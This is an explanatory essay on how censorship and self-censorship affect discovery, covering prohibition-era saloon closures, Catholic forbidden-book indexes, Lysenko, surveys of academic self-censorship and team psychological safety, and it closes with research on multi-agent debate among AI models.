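It is hard to tell whether casual conversation leads to inventions, because people choose whom they talk to. Two inventors who drink together may be friends because they are both inventive. Andrews (2021), in *Bar Talk*, addresses this problem by studying laws that forced people's meeting places to close.

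Many US states banned alcohol before national prohibition began in 1920, and some of their counties had already been dry for years. Andrews compared consistently dry counties with counties in the same state that had long allowed alcohol and had voted to keep it. The state law closed saloons only in the wet counties. Those counties then produced 8 to 18 percent fewer patents a year relative to the dry ones, but their patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years.

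Saloons were a plausible place for inventors to meet. Machinists, carpenters and labourers were among the commonest occupations of inventors in 1910, and skilled workers from different firms met in saloons with names like "Mechanics' Exchange". Several other findings suggest that lost conversation was responsible:

- Patenting fell less among women, who rarely went to saloons.
- It fell less in counties with more churches, barber shops and restaurants, where people could meet instead.
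- Wet counties saw no relative fall in states where voters rejected a ban.
- Neither lower alcohol consumption, an economic slump nor migration explained the fall.

Inventors later found other places to talk, but often talked with different people. Those in wet counties became more likely to work with new partners and moved into new kinds of invention. The number of patents recovered, but the closures had a lasting effect on what people invented.

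The estimate assumes that wet and dry counties would have followed parallel trends without the bans, and they did move together beforehand. The timing is a bigger problem, because many states banned alcohol around the time of the First World War. Leaving out the war years made little difference. But when Andrews used only states whose bans came early enough to avoid overlapping with the war, so few remained that the estimate was very imprecise.

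Besides a place to talk, many saloons had the neighbourhood's first telephone, some lent books, and some helped customers find work. Some of the decline in invention may therefore have come from losing these sources of information rather than from losing conversation.

### Forbidden books

Pope Clement VII liked Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun when he heard about it in 1533. In 1616 the Church condemned the theory as heresy, and it kept Copernicus's work on its list of forbidden books for more than two centuries. Catholic authorities had been issuing such lists, called indexes, since 1544, when the University of Paris published the first formal one.

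*Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) tests whether the bans worked, using a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each index, it compares banned authors with other authors in cities within 500 kilometres. Before the Paris index, an author it later banned had a 2.3 percent chance of appearing in print in a given city and decade. The ban lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two thirds.

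They found no clear effect for the Spanish and Portuguese indexes. In Spain the Inquisition had already been prosecuting authors and printers for decades, so there may have been little left to suppress.

This comparison assumes that a ban on one author doesn't affect the others. But a printer who stops printing a banned author may print an approved one instead, which would make the ban look more damaging than it was. Printing of banned books could also move elsewhere. Printers in Protestant parts of north-eastern Europe produced a growing share of Martin Luther's works as Catholic cities stopped printing them.

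The change was more sudden in Venice, where printers faced little censorship until 1547, when a shift in European power brought the city closer to the Pope. In *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, Comino, Galasso and Graziano compared Venetian printers by how much they had specialised in transgressive books before 1547. Like Becker and his co-authors, they found that censorship affected how much printers published.

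Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, examined whether censorship reduced discovery, not just the printing of banned books. They used data on nearly 3,000 published scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions. The median count fell from 93 for scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749.

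At first, the censors hit the most successful authors. In the earlier of those periods, censored authors had a median of about 1,180 publications. In the later one they had about 170, much closer to everyone else, possibly because talented people had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics for church law. Mill feared that censorship would harm orthodox thinkers in this way.

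Blasutto and de la Croix had no Italy without censorship for comparison, so they built a model of one. It works as follows:

1. Each generation of authors learns from the books it can find, some acceptable to the Church and some revolutionary.
2. Authors combine the best of what they have read with new ideas of their own.
3. Printers choose between acceptable and revolutionary work, according to its quality and price.
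4. The Church removes 18 percent of the revolutionary books, so the next generation learns less from them and produces fewer of its own.

In the model, this modest rate of censorship cut the share of revolutionary authors from 52 to 29 percent. Without censorship, the share would have risen to 62 percent, and the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher by 1680–1749. Other versions of the model gave figures from 27 to 59 percent. About half of the effect came from the shift towards acceptable subjects, and the rest from the loss of the books.

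A 43 percent rise in the average logarithm, from 4.2 to 6.0, means that the geometric mean number of publications becomes about six times as high. The size of this effect depends heavily on the model's assumption that revolutionary learning would have kept improving if the Church had left it alone.

The model has some support. When Blasutto and de la Croix gave it a lower starting point and no censorship, it roughly reproduced the rise of British scholarship. They also estimated that if Italian incomes hadn't fallen, the average logarithm would have been only 12 percent higher. But Britain differed from Italy in more than censorship and income, so the match doesn't show that censorship caused the gap. The evidence that bans kept books out of print is much stronger than the evidence about how much knowledge Italy lost.

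### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

The best-known modern example of suppressed scientific criticism is the career of Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who won Stalin's support in the 1930s. He rejected genetics and taught that plants could pass on changes caused by their surroundings. He promised to improve harvests quickly, and often relied on questionnaires from farms instead of controlled trials.

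Criticising Lysenko became dangerous. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's leading plant geneticist, who died in prison in 1943. At a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy in 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Officials then dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and removed genetics from teaching. Lysenko kept much of his influence until Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964. Meanwhile, scientists abroad had discovered the structure of DNA and begun to decipher the genetic code.

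Poor harvests were evidence against Lysenko's methods, but farm managers and scientists had good reason not to report them. As Mill would have expected, experience didn't correct the mistake while people couldn't discuss it freely.

But like the loss of Tasmania's tools, this is a single case. Collectivised farming, political purges and war also damaged Soviet agriculture and science, and we can't compare the Soviet Union with an otherwise identical country that kept its geneticists. Historians also remember Lysenko because the result was so bad, whereas a censor who suppressed a worthless theory would attract little attention. The case therefore shows that suppression can do great harm, but not how much harm it usually does.

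Comparing genetics with physics helps a little, because both were under the same government. In 1949 Soviet officials planned a similar meeting to purge physics of supposedly foreign ideas but cancelled it. According to a well-known story, the head of the atomic bomb project had warned that there could be no bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics. Soviet physics stayed strong while genetics collapsed. But the state also spent far more on physics, so freedom from Lysenko's kind of control can't explain the whole difference.

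### Secret programmes that worked

The American Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret in 1945, and the highly secret Soviet bomb project succeeded in 1949. These successes are evidence against any claim that discovery requires open exchange with the whole world.

Both projects still relied on the exchange of information. Soviet physicists had detailed information from spies inside the American project. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, director Robert Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium where scientists from different divisions could discuss one another's problems. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, would have preferred to tell people only what they needed for their own jobs.

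The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young technicians worked faster after Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what their calculations were for. They had solved three problems in nine months, but then solved nine in three months and invented better methods. This is one participant's memory, and the technicians may have improved partly through practice. But his account fits the evidence from hidden profiles that people contribute more usefully when they understand the group's task.

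Los Alamos also had large budgets and many of the world's best physicists, and the basic science behind its problem had been published before the war. Its staff were free to criticise one another's technical ideas, unlike Soviet geneticists. A closed laboratory can therefore give its members much of what open exchange offers, at least for a few years and on a well-defined problem.

Much of the harm from secrecy falls on outsiders. During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their work secret. The economist Daniel Gross found that these orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also reduced the number of later inventions that built on it.

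## Surveys of self-censorship and studies of speaking up at work

Governments and churches imposed most of the censorship in these historical cases, but people also withhold opinions that no law forbids. In *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, Calvert (2025) names job loss, ostracism and violence among the penalties that can deter lawful speech. Punishing a few people in these ways can be enough to keep many others quiet. This self-censorship is harder to study than a book ban because there is no list of forbidden titles to examine.

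### Hiding what you think

Duffy and Lafky (2021) imagine a bar where everyone orders beer because it is the acceptable drink, although everyone secretly prefers a piña colada. The economist Timur Kuran calls this behavior preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. Unlike people in an information cascade, who copy others because they think the others may know better, the drinkers know what they want but hide it.

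*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains surprise revolutions with a model in which people weigh their reputation against the discomfort of being insincere. Opposing the government becomes better for a person's reputation as more people do it, so each person joins in once visible opposition reaches their threshold.

The same thing can happen on a small committee. Suppose all five members privately think the chair's plan will fail.

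| Member | Number of others who must object first |
|---|---|
| Ilse | 1 |
| Jonas | 1 |
| Kemal | 2 |
| Lena | 3 |
| Marta | 4 |

Nobody objects, so the plan appears to have unanimous support. Then Ilse has a bad morning and says what she thinks. Jonas, who will object once one other person has, joins her. Kemal needs two others, so he objects next, and soon all five members have objected. If Kemal had needed three, the objections would have stopped with Jonas. The committee would have looked the same beforehand and its members would have held the same private opinions, but only two of them would have objected.

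Kuran argues that this is why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed. Kuran later applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*.

The theory is hard to test because nobody measured people's thresholds before a revolution, and afterward people have good reason to claim they had always opposed the old government.

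### When only extremists speak

Penalties can also change what listeners infer from an opinion. The economist Glenn Loury, in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), assumes that the people most loyal to a community's values usually care most about staying in good standing. If the community punishes a certain remark, loyal members will avoid making it even when they think it is true, and most of those who still make it won't mind being cast out.

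Suppose a party has 90 loyal members and 10 disloyal ones, and half of each group doubts one of its policies. If doubters can speak safely, 45 loyal members and 5 disloyal ones will do so, and any given critic has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal. If the party starts shunning critics and only 3 loyal members and 4 disloyal ones still speak, that chance rises to 57 percent. Listeners then have good reason to suspect critics of disloyalty, which gives the remaining loyal critics another reason to keep quiet.

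Loury concludes that moderates "hoard" their opinions, which can make public debate more polarized than people's actual views. He thinks it is sensible for listeners to ask what kind of person would express a given opinion. Someone who shares our goals has less reason to mislead us, so knowing a speaker's loyalties helps us decide how far to trust her.

But this way of judging speakers can make a group ignore a useful argument. In the 1980s, American campaigners wanted trade sanctions against South Africa's apartheid government. Some lifelong opponents of apartheid, such as Helen Suzman, thought sanctions would do more harm than good. According to Loury, American activists didn't take them seriously, and the best-known proponent of the argument that sanctions would hurt black South Africans was the apartheid government. This association made the argument risky for anyone else to examine,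 whether or not it was right.

### The spiral of silence

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that people who think they are in a minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. In her theory, which she called the spiral of silence, this makes the minority look smaller, so more of its members keep quiet. As AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence* explains, she tested the theory by asking people whether they would discuss a contentious issue with a stranger on a long train journey. Those who thought their side was dominant were much more willing to do so.

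Later research supports a weaker version of the theory. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others share one's opinion and expressing it. This is a small effect. If half of a population thought they were in the majority and half of all people spoke up, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55 percent of those who thought they were in the majority spoke up, compared with 45 percent of the rest. The effect was no weaker online. The correlation was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected their own lives, perhaps because people worry more about losing a friend than about annoying a stranger.

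Most of this research measures people only once, so it can show that those who feel outnumbered speak less, but not that their silence then leads others to stay quiet. Matthes notes in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* that few studies have tested this process over time. His own survey, which asked people about unemployment three times, supported it.

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, looked for the effect in political communities on Reddit. They asked 58 American members to imagine a thread on a controversial topic in which nobody else had yet expressed the participant's view, and to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it. They counted only opinions that the participant thought the community should allow. Across 439 answers, participants gave a rating above 4 in 47 percent of cases when they thought most members agreed with them,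 and in 28 percent when they didn't.

People who felt outnumbered were less willing to post, but more than half of the answers from people who felt they were in the majority also showed no strong wish to post. Silence alone is therefore poor evidence of fear, since many people prefer reading to posting.

### Surveys of professors

*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed recent survey of self-censorship among researchers. Clark and colleagues used interviews with 41 scholars to compile ten conclusions that psychologists regard as taboo. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at leading American universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least part of it.

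For each conclusion, the professors used scales from 0 to 100 to say how confident they were that it was true and whether scholars should be discouraged from testing it. They also imagined the topic coming up at a professional event such as a conference and answered "how reluctant would you feel about sharing your beliefs on this topic openly?" The table gives the average answers for five of the ten conclusions.

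| Conclusion | Confidence that it is true | Reluctance to share beliefs | Support for discouraging research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people | 66 | 43 | 9 |
| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 42 | 6 |
| The social sciences discriminate against conservatives | 52 | 35 | 6 |
| Genes explain at least 10% of the variance in race differences in intelligence test scores | 29 | 40 | 23 |
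| Demographic diversity at work often worsens performance | 21 | 26 | 9 |

For each of the ten conclusions, some professors were certain that it was true and others that it was false. On nine of them, those who thought the conclusion was true were more reluctant to say so. The exception was discrimination against Black people in academia, where those who doubted it were more reluctant. If these reports are accurate, anyone who judged professional opinion from conference discussions would underestimate how much psychologists disagree.

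Professors with tenure, which protects them from dismissal for their opinions, were as reluctant to speak openly as those without it. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure made no difference because it can't protect against the consequences professors fear most. On average, professors rated the risk of being attacked on social media at 64 out of 100, of being ostracized by some peers at 55, and of being fired at only 18.

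Yet most of the professors opposed punishing colleagues for their conclusions. On average, they rated moral concerns about a paper's conclusions 30 out of 100 as a legitimate reason to retract it and 14 as a reason to fire its author. They may therefore overestimate how many colleagues would turn against them, as Kuran's theory would predict. But even a few determined critics can attack someone on social media, so the fear could still be realistic. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reports that between 4 and 11 percent of American faculty in a national survey had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research.

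Only about one in ten of the invited professors responded. They closely resembled the whole group in age, gender, rank and politics, but those with strong feelings about taboos may have been more likely to take part, and the most frightened may have stayed away. The researchers also told participants in advance that the conclusions were taboo, which could have made them report more reluctance.

### Surveys of students and the public

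The largest campus surveys come from the polling company College Pulse and FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free speech. They surveyed 68,510 students at 257 colleges in the first half of 2025. College Pulse's *The 2027 College Free Speech Rankings Are Here* (2026) announced a new round with more than 63,000 responses. The average college received a D−, up from an F the year before, according to News From The States. The score also reflects factors such as how much students trust administrators to defend free speech, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that students censor themselves less.

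FIRE defines self-censorship in its survey as withholding views for fear of social, professional, legal or violent consequences. According to its *2025 College Free Speech Rankings Expose Threats to First Amendment Rights*, 24 percent of somewhat conservative students said in the 2024 survey that they did this "very" or "fairly" often, compared with 15 percent of very liberal students and 12 percent of somewhat liberal ones.

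There was no such gap in the general public. In a 2019 survey by the political scientists James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland, about 40 percent of Americans said they felt less free to speak their minds than they used to, up from 13 percent in 1954, when Senator McCarthy was pursuing suspected communists. Persuasion's *Americans Are Self-Censoring at Record Rates* gives almost identical figures for Democrats and Republicans, 39 and 40 percent. This fits Loury's view that each community has its own taboos. Conservatives and liberals may be equally cautious where the other side is in the majority, such as on a liberal campus or in a conservative town.

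Respondents to that survey compared the present with the past, so someone who once spoke very freely and still speaks fairly freely would count as self-censoring. More generally, in self-reports, a student who decides not to insult a classmate and one who suppresses a sound objection may both say that they held back. The surveys also can't show whether the withheld opinions were true, whether listeners already knew them, or whether a discussion would have gone better with them. And people can report only the opinions they have formed, but Mill worried just as much about the thoughts that timid people never pursue. In *Freedom of Enquiry*, Benn (2020) describes how someone might find no flaw in her reasoning but drop it because everyone around her rejects the conclusion.

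Experiments can detect self-censorship without relying on people to admit it. In *Conformity and Silence*, Morales and Samahita (2025) asked Americans online for their opinions on gender and race. Participants expressed less conservative opinions when they knew their answers might be published. This is direct evidence that an audience changes what people say, but it doesn't show whether the audience missed anything worth hearing.

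### Speaking up at work

Workplaces are better settings for studying whether silence does damage, because researchers can compare how well teams perform. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, found that better-run hospital units had higher recorded rates of medication errors, the opposite of what she expected. She concluded that nurses in those units were probably more willing to report mistakes, rather than making more of them.

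In a study published in 1999, Edmondson measured psychological safety in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Psychological safety is a shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or raising a problem, without the team punishing them. Members rated statements about whether the team held mistakes against people and whether it was hard to ask for help. Managers and others who used a team's work rated the team's performance.

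Teams with more psychological safety put more effort into learning, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors. Teams that did more of this performed better. Members' confidence in their team's ability didn't predict learning after Edmondson controlled for psychological safety. However, the study couldn't rule out that success had made some teams feel safe.

Later research has repeatedly found the same association. In 2017 Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups, and found that those with more psychological safety shared more information, learned more and performed better. In an earlier meta-analysis, Bret Sanner and Stuart Bunderson found that safety was more strongly linked to learning and performance when work was complex or creative. That makes sense if safety helps mainly by letting people share what they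 know, since teams doing routine work have less to discuss. In 2023 Liat Eldor and colleagues found that very high psychological safety was associated with worse performance on routine tasks.

Most of this evidence is correlational, but one experiment shows that rudeness can make a team share less information. Arieh Riskin and colleagues had 24 Israeli medical teams treat a simulated premature baby whose condition was getting worse. A visiting expert made mildly rude remarks to some teams, chosen at random, and neutral remarks to the others. Judges rated the teams' diagnoses on a five-point scale, and the insulted teams averaged 2.6, compared with 3.2 for the others. The insulted teams also shared less information and asked for help less often, which helped explain why they did worse.

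### Should social penalties exist?

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* (2021) that people have a duty to voice their sincere opinions. Everyone depends on a common stock of evidence and arguments that no single person could collect. Suppose there are ten good arguments about a policy, six for it and four against. If social pressure keeps the four out of public debate, even a careful reader will find only the six for it and become far too confident. One person's silence usually does little harm, but the silence of many can distort what everybody believes, much as many small polluters can ruin a river. Joshi accepts that the duty has limits and that the consequences of speaking can sometimes outweigh it.

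The speaker bears any harm from speaking up while others get most of the benefit, so an appeal to duty may not persuade many people. In the committee example, if Ilse speaks up, she frees four colleagues to do the same if Kemal's threshold is two, but she and Jonas are left exposed if it is three. She can't know Kemal's threshold before she speaks.

Without social penalties, a community could discourage lying and abuse only through the law. According to the Hoover Institution, Loury himself grants in his recent book that compulsive liars should face social sanctions. *Self-Censorship and Associational Life in the Liberal Academy* argues that the scholarly value of civility also leads people to censor themselves, with both good and bad effects on debate. Abuse can also discourage people from speaking. If newcomers expect insults, a rule against insults may bring more people into the discussion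 than it keeps out.

J. Nathan Matias tested this in a large science community on Reddit and published the results in 2019. In a random selection of 2,190 discussions, an announcement at the top listed the community's rules, including those against abuse, and said that moderators enforced them. Newcomers' comments became about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and the number of newcomers who commented rose by 70 percent on average. But the rules also covered jokes and off-topic remarks, so the promise of protection from abuse may not explain the whole increase. Matias also didn't measure whether the newcomers improved the discussions.

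Zhao and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in political communities. People with minority opinions were less willing to post where moderators removed a larger share of submissions. The researchers had expected moderation to reassure these people, partly because an earlier study by Kevin Wise and colleagues had found people more willing to join a moderated political forum than an unmoderated one. But Zhao and colleagues compared only twelve communities, and moderators may remove more where members are already hostile. People may also welcome a clear rule but fear frequent removals that they can't predict, and Zhao and colleagues recommend that moderators be more open about how they decide.

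The rules in Matias's experiment mostly concerned how people commented and whether they stayed on topic. Joshi mainly objects to penalties for the opinion itself, however politely expressed, and a rule against abuse doesn't require such penalties.

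## Experiments with groups of AI models

Researchers can control groups of AI models in ways they can't control groups of people. They can fix who belongs to a group, what each member knows and which messages it reads, then run the same discussion again with one thing changed. They can also fill a group with exact copies of one model, which is impossible with people. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of online societies, each with 100 AI agents, and varied how much the agents' assigned personalities differed. In the more varied societies, opinions were more spread out but the agents were less divided into camps. These results may not hold for people, because AI models respond to discussion differently.

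### Answer, read, revise, vote

Most of this research uses a procedure called multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023):

1. Several models, often copies of the same one, answer a question separately.
2. Each model reads the others' answers and reasoning, then answers again. This step usually happens two or three times.
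3. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

The models in this "debate" procedure are not assigned opposing sides. Du and colleagues reported that it improved reasoning and factual accuracy. But the procedure pools the models' answers as well as letting them exchange ideas, and a vote on their first answers would often beat a single answer without any debate. As with people, a test of whether discussion helps should compare the group's answer after discussion with the combined answers from before it.

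### Three different models in a chatroom

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, made that comparison using the same stages as earlier experiments with people in Argentina. Each group contained one small, cheap model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models answered alone, tried to agree in a simulated chatroom, and then usually answered alone again. Their messages were around seven words long, about the same as in the human chats.

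The first task was to estimate the number of plastic disks in photographs of a jar, which held between 38 and 589. The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of twice the true number counted as equally wrong as an estimate of half. The average of three models' separate estimates had a mean squared error of 0.195, compared with 0.164 for the number the three agreed on. The typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5, so the models were poor at the task either way. Models that saw one another's numbers without talking also improved, but by less.

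When the models answered alone again, their individual error was 0.159, down from 0.230 at first. They had the transcript of the discussion and were estimating the same jar, so the improvement doesn't show that they had become better at estimating.

In the second task, the models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which had chosen half for oral presentation and rejected the other half. The ratings that groups agreed on matched the conference's decisions better than the averages of their members' separate ratings did. Those decisions are a noisy measure of quality, and the models may have seen some of the papers in training.

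The models also forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches took place. For 31 of them, the average of the groups' forecasts was more accurate than the average of the forecasts the models made separately. The groups did about as well as the prediction market Polymarket, although the models had no access to news and their training data ended before the tournament draw. But 44 results are too few to rule out a modest difference between the groups and the market.

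Copies of a single model did not improve by talking to each other, on either the jars or the papers. They followed the same procedure as the mixed groups, so extra time to think can't easily explain why the mixed groups improved.

However, the mixed groups did not show an assembly bonus, because in each of these three tasks one model's separate answers were more accurate than the groups' answers. Google's model was best on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's was best on the papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that discussion is still useful because nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best. That is true of an unfamiliar task, but testing the models on a few more jars of disks could have shown which was best at that task.

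### Voting does most of the work

In other experiments, debate helped much less. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested groups of five copies of the same model in *Debate or Vote*, using seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy for two small models in groups where every member read all the others' answers. The debate figures include a final vote.

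| Model | Single answer | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate beat a single answer, but voting without debate did better than both. For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and two rounds of debate came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and debate 76 percent. On the other six sets, the two methods were almost equal on average. Correct answers in arithmetic are easy to demonstrate, so discussion among people should be safest there.

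Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a mathematical model in which each group member treats every answer it reads as one more vote. Suppose each of three copies of an AI model has an urn with three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong". Each copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right with probability 0.6. It then adds one matching ball for each of the group's three answers, including its own. On average, 1.8 of the new balls are marked "right", making 4.8 out of 8, so the probability of a right answer is still 0.6.

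Luck in the first round can raise or lower each copy's chance of being right, but the expected value of that chance stays the same from round to round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The probability that the majority is right, however, falls from 0.648 to 0.642 after one round, because all three copies have added the same balls and their errors are no longer independent.

In this model, a right answer with a good argument counts for no more than a wrong answer with a bad one, so the model leaves out the main thing discussion is supposed to add. In Trouche's experiment with printed arguments, people often switched to the right answer but never away from it. If AI models behaved like that, their accuracy would rise with each round. Choi and colleagues estimated the possible gain by not letting any copy change its answer once it was right. Qwen's average after five rounds then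 rose to 82.9 percent, well above the result from voting. Nobody can use this method in practice, since it requires knowing the right answers.

### Unanimous errors

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared groups that debated with groups whose members reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's, a control that most earlier work lacked. Each group consisted of three copies of the same model and answered a benchmark of 2,400 questions. The researchers ran the experiment with three small models and compared accuracy on the questions with known answers.

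Debate made the majority's answer about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for two of the models, and the gain for the third could have been chance. But all three members of a group agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after separate reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, which made wrong groups look more certain. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time.

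Batra and colleagues also calculated how many independent voters each group was worth:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between members' success on the same question. The group is equivalent to three voters if its members succeed and fail independently (ρ = 0), and to one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after separate reflection. Any group that reaches a consensus will score close to one, even if good arguments led it there. The low figure is therefore a reason not to count three agreeing models as three confirmations, but it does not measure whether debate did any harm.

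The reasoning in a message generally influenced the model reading it more than the bare answer did, so the models were not simply counting how many others gave each answer. But many models that changed their answers had settled on the new one before writing any reasoning of their own, so their written explanations may have justified a decision they had already made from reading the others' messages.

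*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 AI discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Reasoning errors were most common in the first round, while errors in reaching a consensus increased in the second, when members first saw one another's answers. In a sample of 500 successful discussions, 91 percent also contained at least one mistake. Failed groups differed mainly in not correcting their mistakes, and teams made up of copies of one model had more trouble correcting them than mixed teams did.

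On questions that required several facts, letting the models look things up in documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent, while increasing teams from three to seven members made no clear difference. Dietrich and Spiekermann's model similarly implies that discussion can't make up for evidence that nobody in the group has.

Even in a group of different AI models, the majority can outvote a member who is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), models from three companies debated 1,754 questions, and 686 of the debates ended in a two-to-one split. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of these, about one in four. A simple statistical program learned to identify some of the cases where the dissenter was right from features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter kept introducing new arguments. When the program overruled the majority, it corrected a wrong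 answer about four times as often as it replaced a right one. Having another AI model judge the debates gave worse results than keeping the majority's answer.

### Different models and fair comparisons

These results may conflict partly because the groups differed in diversity. Copies of one model have the same strengths, so debate among them can't give more influence to a member with more knowledge. Debate in a mixed group can do this if the members that are right keep their answers while the others change theirs. Becker's experiments showed the same pattern in human networks whose estimates improved.

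*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this. The researchers had panels of seven AI judges discuss which of two statements was true, after instructing some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers.

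| Panel | Minority was right and switched | Minority was wrong and switched | Accuracy before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% | 50.9% to 48.1% |
| Different models | 11.1% | 27.8% | 58.3% to 64.3% |

When the judges on a panel were copies of the same model, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. On panels of different models, the reverse was true, and discussion improved accuracy. The judges on the mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

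Mixing different models does not reliably make debate worthwhile. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups of small models usually scored between the best and worst groups made up of copies of one model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three different models, which produced nine answers, with a vote on nine answers that the same models gave separately. The vote was slightly more accurate. Voting across different small models was much better than relying on the best one, but debate added nothing to that advantage.

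The baseline therefore matters as much as which models are in the group. *PACE* (2026) points out that an earlier result in favour of mixed debate compared it only with single answers, which are the easiest standard to beat. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used a harder one, the average of the same models' separate answers, but gave the separate models less computation than the groups. More computation would probably not have closed the gap on the jar estimates, since the average of 12 groups' agreed numbers was more accurate than the average of all 36 separate estimates.

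The kind of question may matter too. Their models gave numbers, ratings and probabilities, while most of the less favourable experiments asked for one correct answer. When people exchange ideas, their average estimate can become more accurate, but if they are voting on an answer, a wrong majority can grow. The same may be true of models, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether it is.

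### Where models differ from people

If AI groups behaved like human groups, researchers could test new meeting rules on models before trying them on people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested how closely the two match by replaying 100 of the DeliData discussions of the four-card problem with AI agents. Each agent took the place of one participant and started with that person's initial answer.

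The AI groups reached unanimous agreement far more often than the human groups. In the 45 groups where every human participant had spoken, 51.1 percent of the human groups ended with everyone giving the same answer. The figure was 85.2 percent with an AI model in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6 percent with the same model in a mode that reasons at length before answering. The restriction to those 45 groups matters because about a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the AI agents almost always spoke.

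Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the models couldn't rely on a famous answer. In the reasoning mode, nearly all groups still agreed, but 74 percent of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer.

Agents seemed to reach agreement differently in the two modes. On the original problem, hiding the other agents' messages cut full agreement from 87 to 31 percent in chat mode, but only from 100 to 91 percent in reasoning mode. The reasoning agents were mostly solving the problem separately and arriving at the same answer, so discussion contributed little to their agreement.

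On matters of opinion, models may instead change their positions too little. In a small comparison with five classroom groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, Shao's agents held on to their assigned opinions more than the students did. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models debate 50 political and social questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The instructions strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed, but the models ended with the same answer they started with in 92 to 97 percent of cases. A simulated debate can therefore sound like an exchange of views even when almost none of the models' positions have changed.

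People and models can also differ as an audience. In the main part of their study, Carro and colleagues had two copies of a strong AI model argue for opposing statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. The judges only read the arguments, so the setup is closer to Mill's contest before a disinterested bystander than to multi-agent debate. The share of human judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be the false one.

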